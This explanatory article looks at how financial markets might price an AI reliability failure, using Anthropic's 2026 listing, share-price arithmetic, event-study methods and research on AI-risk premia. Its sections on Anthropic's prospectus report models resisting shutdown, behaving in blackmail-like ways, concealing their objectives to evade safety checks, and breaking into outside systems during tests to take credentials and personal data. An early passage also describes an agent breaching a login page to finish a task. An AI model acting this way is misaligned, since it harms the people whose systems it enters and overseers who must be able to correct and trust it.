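# How Financial Markets Might Price an AI Reliability Failure

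## How an AI failure reaches a share price

An AI reliability failure occurs when an AI system does something harmful or useless that its maker or user did not intend. If the companies involved are publicly traded, their share prices can reflect the expected damage within hours, because investors buy and sell based on what they think the failure will cost. Economists have used share prices this way for decades to estimate the cost of air crashes, product recalls and accounting frauds. There is little such evidence for AI because the companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, have mostly been private or divisions of much larger groups. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first major AI laboratory to go public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its shares had traded for only eleven days by 4 December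 2026.

People who hold or study shares exposed to an AI failure want to know whether investors have already marked prices down for that risk, and how much further prices would fall if a failure occurred. Both answers depend on what determines a share price.

### Which events count

Suppose a bank's chatbot accidentally gives a customer the wrong repayment date and the customer pays a penalty. Such failures are common and usually inexpensive. The bank probably bears the cost first, since the customer dealt with the bank. The developer that supplied the model loses money only if the bank claims compensation or takes its business elsewhere.

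An agent, which is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, can do more damage than a chatbot, which only answers. For example, an agent asked by a researcher to collect health statistics might reach a login page, find a flaw in the site and break in to finish the job. It may have lacked robustness, meaning that its good behaviour broke down in a situation unlike those in its training. Or it may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or shows behaviour its developers did not intend. Outsiders will seldom know which on the first day, but they will care because a flaw in one product costs less to repair than a flaw in the way a company trains all its models.

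Deliberate misuse alone is not a reliability failure, even if the model's maker did not want it, because a model that helps a criminal with a ransomware attack has done what its user asked. The distinction is less clear if the criminal had to trick the model past its safeguards, since the safeguards then failed in a way the maker did not intend. An estimate that pools such cases with break-ins by AI agents will be hard to interpret.

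### From the event to the price

A share gives its owner a claim on the cash a company will have left after paying its bills. Cash in ten years' time is worth less than cash today, so investors discount it. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the amounts they expect in each future year, and r is the yearly return they require, the share is worth

V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

When the cash grows at a steady rate g forever, and g is smaller than r, the sum reduces to V = C₁/(r − g). If investors expect a company to generate $4 of cash per share next year, expect that cash to grow 5% a year, and require a 9% return, each share is worth $4/(0.09 − 0.05), or $100. The table shows several ways a failure can change that value, one at a time.

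| Consequence of the failure | New value of the share |
|---|---|
| Fines and compensation of $3 a share, due at once | $97.00 |
| A halt in development that makes all cash arrive a year late | $91.74 |
| Departing customers take 10% of the cash for good | $90.00 |
| New regulation cuts growth from 5% to 4.5% | $88.89 |
| Investors require 9.5% instead of 9% | $88.89 |

The first four rows work through the cash-flow channel and the last through the discount-rate channel. In this example, cutting growth or raising the required return by half a percentage point does more harm than losing a tenth of the business, because the effect compounds over every later year. The required return is what investors can earn safely plus compensation for risk. The ten-year US Treasury yield, which measures the safe part, stood at 5.02% on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens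 on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

For a young company, delay can matter far more than fines. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates a buyer's return over ten years at $2 trillion, the price then in circulation, assuming Anthropic's revenue eventually grew at the pace of Alphabet's best decade. The buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year if revenue next year were about $193 billion, but only 2.2% to 4.5%, less than a Treasury bond pays, if it were about $82 billion. A failure that deprived Anthropic of one year of very fast growth could move the buyer's return from the higher range towards the lower one. By comparison, a $15 billion fine would take 1% off a company worth $1.5 trillion.

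Losing revenue does more damage to a company with high fixed costs. Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next twelve months (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue at about $16.9 billion, or some $68 billion a year, which roughly matches the coming year's computing bill. If customers left after a failure, Anthropic would still owe that bill. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private share sale, which could help cover the shortfall (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). But a company that must raise more money later is also exposed to the higher required return in the last row of the table, because it would have to sell new shares for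 less.

This arithmetic doesn't give a reliable value in dollars. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, complained fairly that the inputs matter more than the mathematics, but exaggerated in suspecting that the gap between valuations of $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion came down to whether the analyst assumed perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. At a required return of 9%, the extra half point adds about 9% to the valuation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported that the research firm New Constructs thought Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, less than a tenth of its price at listing. The model is more useful for estimating roughly what percentage a given shock adds to or takes off a price, whatever the price was.

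### Expected loss and risk premium

A failure that has not yet happened can lower a share price in two ways, which people often confuse. One is through the expected loss. If investors see a 10% chance of an event that would destroy 20% of a company's value, the expected loss is 2%, so they will pay $98 for a share otherwise worth $100, even if they are indifferent to risk. Because the discount only offsets the expected loss, someone who buys at $98 earns the ordinary required return on average.

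A risk premium is extra return on top of that, and investors can demand it only for risk they cannot remove by holding many shares. Suppose a developer's agent does something so alarming that its customers move to two rivals. An investor who owns all three shares loses on one and gains on the others, so they need no extra return for this risk, and competition among such buyers keeps the premium near zero. If the same event instead leads governments to halt the training of large models everywhere, all three shares fall, along with chipmakers' shares and pension funds that track the whole market. This risk is systematic, so investors will hold the shares only at a higher required return. An increase of half a percentage point was enough to take the $100 share down to $88.89.

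So most embarrassing incidents should carry an expected loss but little or no premium, while an event that could stop the industry should carry both. A premium shows up as higher average returns over many years, so eleven days of trading in Anthropic's shares are too few to detect one.

### The size of the surprise

If investors have allowed for a failure in advance, the price falls by less than the full loss when it comes. Call the probability they assign to it p, and the fraction of value it would destroy L. (L cannot exceed 100%, since the law limits shareholders' liability to what they have put in.) With V as the value of a share that faced no such risk, the price beforehand is V(1 − pL) and the price afterwards is V(1 − L). The proportional fall is therefore

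1 − (1 − L)/(1 − pL) = L(1 − p)/(1 − pL)

With p at 10% and L at 20%, a failure cuts the share price from $98 to $80, a fall of 18.4%. If the danger passes, the price rises to $100, a gain of about 2%. The gain is nine times as likely as the loss but one-ninth the size, so the expected change is zero. In the next table, L stays at 20% and only what investors expected varies.

| Probability investors gave the failure | Price before | Price after | Fall |
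|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100.00 | $80.00 | 20.0% |
| 1% | $99.80 | $80.00 | 19.8% |
| 10% | $98.00 | $80.00 | 18.4% |
| 50% | $90.00 | $80.00 | 11.1% |
| 90% | $82.00 | $80.00 | 2.4% |

Unless investors thought a failure fairly likely, almost the whole loss still arrives on the day, as the table shows. Commentators often explain a muted reaction by saying that investors had "priced it in". That explanation is plausible for chatbot errors, which everyone expects in some number every month, but much less so for a rare event such as an agent breaking into a hospital's systems.

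The formula also shows why a small fall is ambiguous. If a share drops 2% on news of a failure, the failure may have been a complete surprise that destroyed 2% of the company's value. It could also have destroyed 17%, if investors had already given it a 90% chance. Earlier prices help to separate the two cases, because in the second the share should have fallen by about 15% over the preceding weeks or months as the failure came to look likely. An analyst who measures only the fall on the day of the announcement will miss most of that loss.

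The formula treats L as known, but investors are guessing at it on the first day and may revise their guess for weeks. It also treats the failure as a single event. If one break-in persuades investors that more will follow, the fall in the share price also includes the expected cost of those later failures, so L is larger than the damage from the first. When the risk is systematic, investors who dislike it will price shares as if p were higher than the frequency they expect, so a p inferred from prices overstates their forecast.

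### Which shares carry the risk in December 2026

Anthropic offers the most direct exposure. It sold shares at $83 in its initial public offering, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT (Anthropic, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, closed that day at $97.17 and ended the next at $88.91. On 4 December they reached a record $124.17 before dropping to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m. in New York, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). That was down 5.45% on the day but 38% above the offer price.

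Buyers of Anthropic's shares get little control over the company. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose board must legally weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of other people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. After a serious failure, the board could choose a longer halt than shareholders would like, and they could not outvote it. It is unclear whether this makes the shares worth less, because the same arrangement might make a serious failure less likely.

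Reports of Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading conflict because they use different share prices and different share counts. Bhuiyan (2026) reported $1.3 trillion in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, using the closing price, which implies about 13.4 billion shares. Constantin's figure of more than $2 trillion used the opening price and implies about 18 billion. The smaller count covers only shares outstanding. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, took a figure of 13.09 billion from the prospectus as it stood on 10 November, and the company then sold about 0.3 billion more shares than planned. The larger count is fully diluted, meaning it adds options, restricted stock units and other securities that may become shares later. At the closing price of $97.17, Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion on the first count and $1.75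 trillion on the second.

Data pages can add to the confusion over share counts. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a value of $1.27 trillion at $96.00 a share, which fits the smaller of the two main counts. It also listed 7.58 billion shares outstanding, which does not match that count, though the figure may cover only one class of share. At $114.44 a share, the two main counts give values of about $1.5 trillion and $2.1 trillion, so a 10% fall would cost shareholders either $153 billion or $206 billion. Reporting the fall as a percentage avoids having to choose between the counts.

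Other listed companies also carry the risk, but their other businesses dilute it. SpaceX, which listed in June and was worth about $1.95 trillion in mid-November, has rocket and satellite businesses and also owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Alphabet develops Gemini through Google and invested about $10 billion in Anthropic at its listing. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and also bought Anthropic shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is a large shareholder in OpenAI.

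An AI failure could also hurt chipmakers. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of TSMC joined Google and Microsoft in buying $26.0 billion of Anthropic's stock in the private sale. The holding is trivial for most of them, as the entire $26.0 billion equalled 0.7% of Nvidia's market value at the time. Orders for their chips matter more, because a developer that loses customers or has to stop training needs fewer chips. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered financing to help pay for it and, as Zinner pointed out, now owns about $1 billion of the shares, so one failure could cost it sales, loan repayments and part of its investment.

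OpenAI has no listed shares. *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that it plans to go public in 2027, and until then investors have to trade on news about it through other companies. On 4 December, after reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion was nearly 20% below its internal target, AMD fell 8.02% and Broadcom 7.82% (*Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The S&P 500 lost 1.47%, even though most shares outside technology rose during the session (*Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street*, AP, 2026), because a handful of companies made up so much of the index. No AI system had failed that day, but news of a failure at OpenAI would probably affect share prices in the same way. The size of the fall is a less certain guide, because Nvidia also dropped 7.81% amid reports that it would miss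 a deadline for its quarterly accounts, and nobody can say how much of the day's loss each story caused.

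## Checking whether the risk is already in the price

Estimates of what an AI company's shares would be worth if AI systems never failed are too imprecise to show whether the market price already reflects the risk of failure. The expected loss in the earlier example lowered the price by only 2%, while published valuations of Anthropic in late 2026 differed by a factor of about ten.

That leaves indirect evidence. If investors demand a premium for AI risk, shares more exposed to it should earn higher returns on average, and economists can test whether they do. They can also look at what investors have read about AI failures and what they ask companies about, since investors are unlikely to allow for a risk they have never considered. A test of returns can detect a risk premium but not an expected loss, because a discount for an expected loss leaves average returns unchanged. Evidence of what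 investors read and ask about shows that they had a reason to mark the shares down, but not whether they did.

### A test built from newspaper articles

Some companies' shares tend to fall when AI risk is in the news, and others tend to rise. If heavy coverage marks a bad time for investors generally, people will hold the shares that fall only for a higher average return. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) looked for this higher return by measuring how much AI-risk news appeared each day, how each share responded, and whether that response predicted later returns.

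Shen started with 387,051 articles that The Wall Street Journal published between January 2016 and December 2025. Of these, 7,787 contained at least one AI term, such as "chatbot" or "neural network", and at least one word for risk, such as "danger" or "fear". Shen sorted them into 18 topics using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. An article can belong to several topics, so a story about a data centre might count partly as investment news and partly as energy news. To remove topics that had little to do with AI risk, Shen read the 20 most typical articles in each, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a second reader, and dropped the four topics in which fewer than five of the 20 described a harm from AI.

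To label the other 14, Shen used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which groups 1,725 risks from earlier frameworks into seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Software compared the 50 most characteristic words of each topic with the repository's definitions and kept only the closest matches. Only four domains matched any topic: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

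Because investors react to what they did not expect, Shen forecast each day's coverage of each of the four domains from the previous day's coverage and kept the difference between the forecast and the actual amount. Shen then estimated each company's beta, which measures how strongly its shares tended to rise (a positive beta) or fall (a negative beta) on the trading day after unexpectedly heavy coverage. Shen re-estimated the betas every month from the previous three, six or twelve months of daily returns, allowing for overall market movements.

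At the end of each month, Shen then sorted the shares into five groups by beta and calculated what an investor would have earned over the following month by buying the highest group and selling short the lowest. Some of that return may have nothing to do with AI news. For example, the highest group might contain more small companies, whose shares have tended to earn different returns from those of large ones. The alpha is the return left after subtracting what the market, company size and other known factors explain.

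Shen also ran Fama–MacBeth regressions, a standard method that uses all of the roughly 3,700 shares rather than only the two extreme groups. For each month, the regression estimates how much more a share returned for each extra unit of beta. The average of these monthly estimates is the price of the risk, and the more they vary, the more easily that average could be due to chance. Researchers summarise this in a t-statistic, the average divided by its standard error, and usually treat a value of about 2 or more as evidence of a real effect.

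Only the misinformation factor passed. Its portfolios earned alphas of 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or roughly 6% to 7% a year, and the price of its risk was positive and statistically significant in all 30 versions of the regression. None of the 90 estimates for the other three domains was significant.

### What the premium is for

The news behind the factor was mostly about government, so the factor is not clear evidence that investors fear AI-generated falsehoods. All of the news came from a single topic, whose most typical words included "trump", "president", "tiktok" and "election". The articles Shen found behind the factor's peaks mainly covered the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and state laws, the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and voluntary commitments by technology companies.

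The direction of the premium also rules out the simplest reading, that heavy coverage meant bad news. Shares that rose on heavy coverage earned more. If the coverage had been bad news, those shares would have worked as insurance, and investors would have accepted a lower return on them. Shen therefore reads a surge in coverage as good news, because it usually meant that the rules for AI were becoming clearer. On this view, investors want extra return for holding shares that do badly when the rules are unclear. This is plausible and fits Shen's finding that companies with high betas were expanding their assets faster, since such companies have more to lose from uncertainty about regulation. But Shen arrived at the explanation after seeing the results. Beforehand, Shen had predicted only that misinformation was the domain most likely to carry a premium, without predicting its direction.

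The only premium this test found is for uncertainty about regulation. A reliability failure could add to that uncertainty, but it could also lead to lost customers, delayed products or lawsuits, and the test did not measure how investors price those risks.

The domain most relevant here, AI system safety, failures and limitations, matched none of the 14 topics, so it produced no factor and Shen never tested whether it carries a premium. The newspaper did cover AI failures. One of Shen's examples of relevant articles is about Microsoft limiting the use of its Bing chatbot after it gave unhinged responses. The topic with the most AI-risk content, built around words such as "model", "system" and "chatgpt", was assigned 71% to malicious use and 29% to privacy. News of failures probably ended up in those two factors, mixed with stories about hackers and military drones.

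Shen did not expect failures to carry a premium yet, because most hurt the users of one system. Investors can diversify that kind of risk away. The argument is sound for a faulty chatbot but weaker for a flaw in a model that thousands of companies use, and the test does not settle the question.

### How well the result holds up

The portfolio evidence for the misinformation factor is weaker than the alphas suggest. Before adjustment for known factors, the highest group beat the lowest by 0.43% a month, with a t-statistic of 1.52, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Adjustment raises the figure, but only two of the five sets of known factors that Shen used give a t-statistic above 2.

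A more serious problem is that the differences in exposure almost disappear after the portfolios are formed. When Shen sorted the shares, the gap in beta between the highest and lowest groups was 0.0916. Over the following month it was 0.0044, about a twentieth as large. Some shrinkage is normal, because a beta estimated from three months of daily returns is partly noise, and the extreme groups collect the shares with the noisiest estimates. But if the two groups barely differed in exposure to AI news while an investor held them, it is hard to attribute the difference in their returns to that exposure. In the factor's favour, the five groups kept their order in the following month, which did not happen in the other domains.

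Shen calculated 75 alphas for each domain by varying the method for estimating betas and the set of known factors to subtract. For misinformation, 24 of the 75 were significant at the 10% level, and 10 of those were also significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce seven or eight at the 10% level, so 24 looks like more than chance. However, all 75 use the same roughly nine years of share prices, so one lucky stretch could raise many of them together. None of the significant alphas came from betas estimated over twelve months.

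The regressions are the best evidence for the premium. It remains when the news is forecast in three other ways, and it also appears in the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the AI boom did not create it. But as Shen describes them, the regressions give a tiny company the same weight as Microsoft, whereas the portfolios weight companies by market value. The premium may be stronger among small firms, which would make it less useful for judging the shares of AI developers and their suppliers. The factor may also have picked up general political news in the early years, since only 0.31% of the newspaper's articles dealt with AI risk in 2016, against 7.70% in 2025. Shen's figures provide some evidence against this, because the surprises were almost unrelated to changes in a standard index of economic policy uncertainty.

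### Studies of regulation, adoption and hacking

*Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Kris Shen, 2025) also found a premium connected with regulation. It measured exposure by how much managers and analysts talked about AI in companies' conference calls between 2009 and 2024. In portfolios dominated by large companies, those with the most AI talk earned 0.67% to 0.99% a month more than known factors could explain. In portfolios that counted every company equally, the companies with the most AI talk earned less than the others. Kris Shen argues that large, established users of AI carry the risk of new rules, while smaller newcomers behave like growth companies, which tend to earn lower returns. A stricter method that allows for missing factors gave mostly insignificant premiums, perhaps because 168 months of data were too few.

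The two authors disagree about how regulation affects share prices. Yanhui Shen treats news like President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as welcome clarity. But Kris Shen found that over the ten trading days after the order, the companies most exposed to AI did 1.84 percentage points worse than the least exposed, though the gap was smaller when large companies were excluded. Both could be right, since companies that talk about AI are not necessarily the ones whose shares rise on news about AI policy. Still, an analyst should hesitate before assuming that rules made after a failure would calm investors or frighten them.

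Exposure to the growth of AI use has earned much more. OpenRouter passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI traffic. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses its records from January 2024 to April 2026 to measure weekly growth in AI use and estimate how closely each company's shares followed it. The fifth of companies whose shares followed it most closely beat the fifth whose shares followed it least by 0.604% a week, or more than 30% a year.

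That is far too much to be an ordinary reward for risk. Borri and colleagues acknowledge that investors may have been learning, week by week, which companies would profit from AI. The returns partly fit that explanation. The most exposed companies did 1.7% better than the least exposed in the five days around the release of a leading model, although a smaller weekly gap remained when the researchers excluded the release weeks. Their measure may be more useful for finding the shares that would lose value if a failure made people use AI less, but it doesn't show that investors have earned a premium for that risk.

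*Cybersecurity Risk* (2023) by Florackis and colleagues, which Yanhui Shen cites, provides a precedent for a premium on technology failures. It found that US investors price companies' exposure to cyberattacks. Investors can't fully diversify this risk away, because companies share software and one flaw can expose thousands of them together. The same could become true of AI as more companies rely on a handful of models. The two risks also overlap, because a company whose systems an AI agent breaks into has suffered a cyber incident. Part of the risk to victims may therefore already be priced as cyber risk, though this would not cover the risk to the developer whose agent did the damage.

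A direct test would need a daily record of news about AI failures, separate from news about policy and crime. It would also need many years of data. The unadjusted return on the misinformation portfolios had a t-statistic of 1.52 after 105 months. With the same average and variability, it would take about 15 years of data to reach 2, and a premium half that size would take about 60 years. Yanhui Shen's articles also end in December 2025, before AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026 and before any major AI laboratory had listed its shares.

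### What Anthropic told investors

Disclosure gives quicker evidence, because a company selling shares in the United States must first describe its risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, appeared on 26 October, 24 days before trading began. It left the share price blank, so buyers could read the warnings before bidding. Some of the contents were already known, because TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) had reported in September that Reuters had seen an early draft with about 80 pages on risk.

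*Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The causes Anthropic listed were misalignment with human intentions, mistakes in specifying an objective, and self-preserving behaviour. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes that the company also said models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.

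A less familiar warning concerned Anthropic's own work, where its models write a large and growing share of the code and do more and more of the research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported the company's concern that misaligned models doing this work could undermine the research, introduce weaknesses into its systems or spoil the training of later models. Anthropic also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

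That last admission deserves more weight in pricing the shares than the talk of catastrophe. Outsiders can't inspect a model's aims, so they rely heavily on the developer's own tests to estimate how likely a failure is. If those tests are becoming less reliable, a good result should reassure investors less than it used to. Investors would then know less about the probability of a failure, even if it hadn't risen.

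Anthropic also reported actual incidents in which four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. In one case, Mills wrote, the model found a password, used it to obtain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to escape oversight. If that is right, the failure lay in how people set up the tests rather than in how Anthropic trains its models.

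Investors had known about most of this for months. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which helped run the tests, had left a connection open. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that by 10 September Anthropic had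 searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four tests in which models had reached the open internet.

The prospectus contained at least one detail that was not in the July announcement. In July, according to Xinhua, Anthropic had found no evidence that sensitive information had been stolen or exposed, but in October it stated that a model had accessed an individual's personal information. That detail may come from the fourth case, which the company found later. Either way, someone who relied on the July announcement would have underestimated how serious the cases were.

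Everyone who bought at $83 in November could therefore have known about the break-ins, and the price includes whatever weight buyers gave them. We can't determine how much weight that was. Anthropic had no listed shares in July, so there was no share price to measure on the day of the first announcement. Even if it had been listed by October, the prospectus included its accounts and ownership arrangements along with the warnings, so a single day's price change could not have shown the effect of the warnings alone.

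### What analysts said they discuss

Investors may have had the information without using it. In September 2026, Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* asked market professionals about warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could destroy humanity. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said investors didn't generally ask in meetings whether a company might end civilisation. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue because the companies had grown so fast.

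Singh's comments also suggested that the warnings could help the shares, because if AI is dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. This might hold for the industry's total sales, especially after attacks by criminals. It is much less convincing for a developer whose own model caused the damage, since customers can buy their defences from another company.

Two other interviewees disagreed, for different reasons. The investor Paul Kedrosky described opinion as "all over the map" and said some investors worried that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic, diluting other investors' stakes. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, thought it telling that Anthropic's own founder and chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put a number on the danger. According to Nolan, Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between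 10% and 25%. But Malek was far more worried about operational or security failures, citing CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

Malek's answer is the most useful of the four because it separates two risks that the others treated as one. An analyst who never discusses human extinction may still think carefully about the risk of a faulty product. Axios mostly asked about extinction, so the interviews provide good evidence that it seldom features in valuations, but almost no evidence about whether investors allow for ordinary failures. Four interviews are also a small sample, and AI shares fell that same month after calls to slow development, so investors did react to some warnings.

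### Whether long risk sections inform investors

Anthropic's warnings were exceptionally long. They filled 93 of 335 pages, while those of SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer, filled 38 of more than 250, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Mills counted 69,800 words for Anthropic, 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Quantinuum's total is a reason not to treat length as a measure of danger, because its section was more than three times as long as Meta's even though few people fear that a quantum computer will act against its maker's intentions.

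Listed companies describe AI risk in their annual reports. Kris Shen collected examples from US companies, which discussed the opportunities in AI and the uncertainty over regulation. These passages are of limited help in pricing a reliability failure, because a company can write at length about new laws without explaining what would happen if its own system went wrong.

Lawyers have a reason to add warnings whether or not investors learn anything from them. A shareholder who loses money will find it harder to claim that a company hid a risk if the company described it in the prospectus, and an extra paragraph is easy to add. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research gave Ortutay a more charitable explanation, that the rules oblige companies to set out risks very clearly so that people understand what they are buying. Both explanations can be right, because a warning that protects the company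 can also be true.

Candour also carries legal risk. The State of AI, an online publication, argued that describing the danger as bluntly as Anthropic's own staff do would give lawyers and short sellers a filed admission that the core product might be catastrophically dangerous. A filing that played down the danger would contradict what one of the company's senior alignment researchers had said in public. A company in that position is likely to mention every risk without emphasising any of them.

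The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had done roughly that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as a routine problem and played down the danger "quite a lot". Mills, by contrast, called its risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. They were using different standards, since the warnings are extreme compared with those of other companies selling shares but mild compared with what some of Anthropic's employees say they believe.

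Risk sections seem to contain real information when studied across many companies. In a 2023 study that Yanhui Shen cites, Lopez-Lira used them to identify risks that affect many firms' shares at once. But that method depends on comparing thousands of companies, so it cannot be used to tell whether one unusual prospectus changed anyone's mind. For a single company, it is more helpful to separate what has already happened from what the company says might happen. Anthropic's statement that people have circumvented its safeguards, and may do so again, belongs in the first group. The table sorts some of Anthropic's other disclosures the same way and suggests, for each, what would still be a surprise.

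| What Anthropic disclosed | Had it happened? | What would still be news |
|---|---|---|
| Models entered outside systems during tests | Yes | A break-in that did lasting damage, or one by a model working for a customer |
| Models got around some safety techniques | Yes | A model on sale that had concealed its aims throughout testing |
| Its ability to measure alignment may decline | Not stated as fact | An admission that it could no longer vouch for a model on sale |
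| Misaligned models could spoil its research or later models | Not stated as fact | A halt in sales while it retrained the affected models |

Another incident like those in the first row, discovered in old test records, should barely move the shares, because buyers had good reason to expect more of them. The events in the right-hand column could move the shares much more. Investors could have imagined each of them from reading the prospectus, but may still have thought them unlikely. If investors gave the halt in sales a 5% chance and it would destroy 30% of Anthropic's value, the shares would fall by 28.9% when the news came.

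## Measuring what a failure cost the firm's shareholders

When a company's shares fall after a failure becomes public, the failure may account for only part of the fall. The whole market may have dropped that day, or the company may have published poor results the same morning. An event study estimates what the shares would have returned without the news and treats the difference between that estimate and the actual return as the effect of the news. Like any price fall, this effect leaves out whatever loss investors had already allowed for. According to *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997), economists have used some form of the method since a 1933 study of stock splits. Lawyers also use it to assess damages.

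### From a price fall to a dollar loss

An analyst first finds the event date, which *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) defines as the day the market first learns of the event. This may be long after the failure happened. For the break-ins by Anthropic's models, the event date would be 30 July 2026, when the company announced them, not the earlier days when the models entered other organisations' systems. The hour of the announcement also matters. In a sample of 600 earnings announcements, MacKinlay found that companies with disappointing results lost 0.68% on the day and another 0.20% the day after, probably because some had announced after the market closed. If the hour is unknown, it is safer to count both days.

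The analyst then chooses an event window, the days over which to count the loss, and an earlier estimation window, which shows how the share normally behaves. The two should not overlap, because the failure would then distort the estimate of normal behaviour. MacKinlay used 250 trading days for the estimation window. Its exact length matters little once it exceeds about 100 days, according to EventStudyTools' *event study application blueprint*.

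Next comes the market model, a regression fitted to the estimation window:

R = α + βM + ε

R is the share's return on a given day and M is the market's. Beta (β) is the number of percentage points the share tends to move when the market moves by one, whereas Shen's betas measured sensitivity to AI news. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on a day when the market is flat, and the residual (ε) is the rest of the day's return. The regression also gives σ, the standard deviation of the residuals, which measures how much the share moves on an ordinary day for reasons other than the market.

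The abnormal return on each day of the event window is the actual return minus the one the model predicts, and the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR, is the sum over the window:

AR = R − (α + βM)

CAR = AR₁ + AR₂ + … + AR_d

To judge whether a CAR could be ordinary noise, the analyst divides it by the noise to expect over d days:

t = CAR / (σ√d)

By convention, a t-statistic above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Multiplying the cumulative abnormal return (CAR) by the company's market value just before the event window gives the abnormal gain or loss in dollars.

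Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion and its shares fall 6.0% on the day a failure becomes public, while the market falls 1.0%. With a beta of 1.5 and an alpha of zero, the model predicts a fall of 1.5%. The abnormal return is therefore −4.5%, a loss of $22.5 billion. If the residuals have a daily standard deviation of 2%, the t-statistic is −2.25, so the loss is statistically significant. The next table shows how the result changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

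| Assumption | Abnormal return | Loss | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | −4.5% | $22.5 billion | −2.25 |
| No adjustment for the market | −6.0% | $30.0 billion | −3.00 |
| Beta of 1 | −5.0% | $25.0 billion | −2.50 |
| Beta of 2 | −4.0% | $20.0 billion | −2.00 |
| Next day included, when the share regains 1% in a flat market | −3.5% | $17.5 billion | −1.24 |
| Standard deviation of 4% on days with big news | −4.5% | $22.5 billion | −1.13 |

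Either of the two defensible changes at the bottom of the table makes the result statistically insignificant. Even the original estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from a loss of 0.6% to one of 8.4%, or about $3 billion to $42 billion. A headline that the failure "wiped out $22.5 billion" would give only the middle of that range.

### How much one event can prove

A test on a single event will usually miss a moderate loss. MacKinlay calculated that when the true loss and the standard deviation are both 2%, the test detects the loss 17% of the time with one company, 61% with five, and 99% with twenty. If the standard deviation is 4%, the chance with one company drops to 8%, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms. A statistically insignificant result for one AI company is therefore poor evidence that a failure did no harm.

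Statistically significant results can overstate the loss. In the example, an abnormal return must reach 3.92% to count as significant. If the true loss were 2%, every significant estimate of a loss would be at least 1.96 times the true figure. Since people are more likely to write about dramatic cases, published losses from single failures will tend to be too large.

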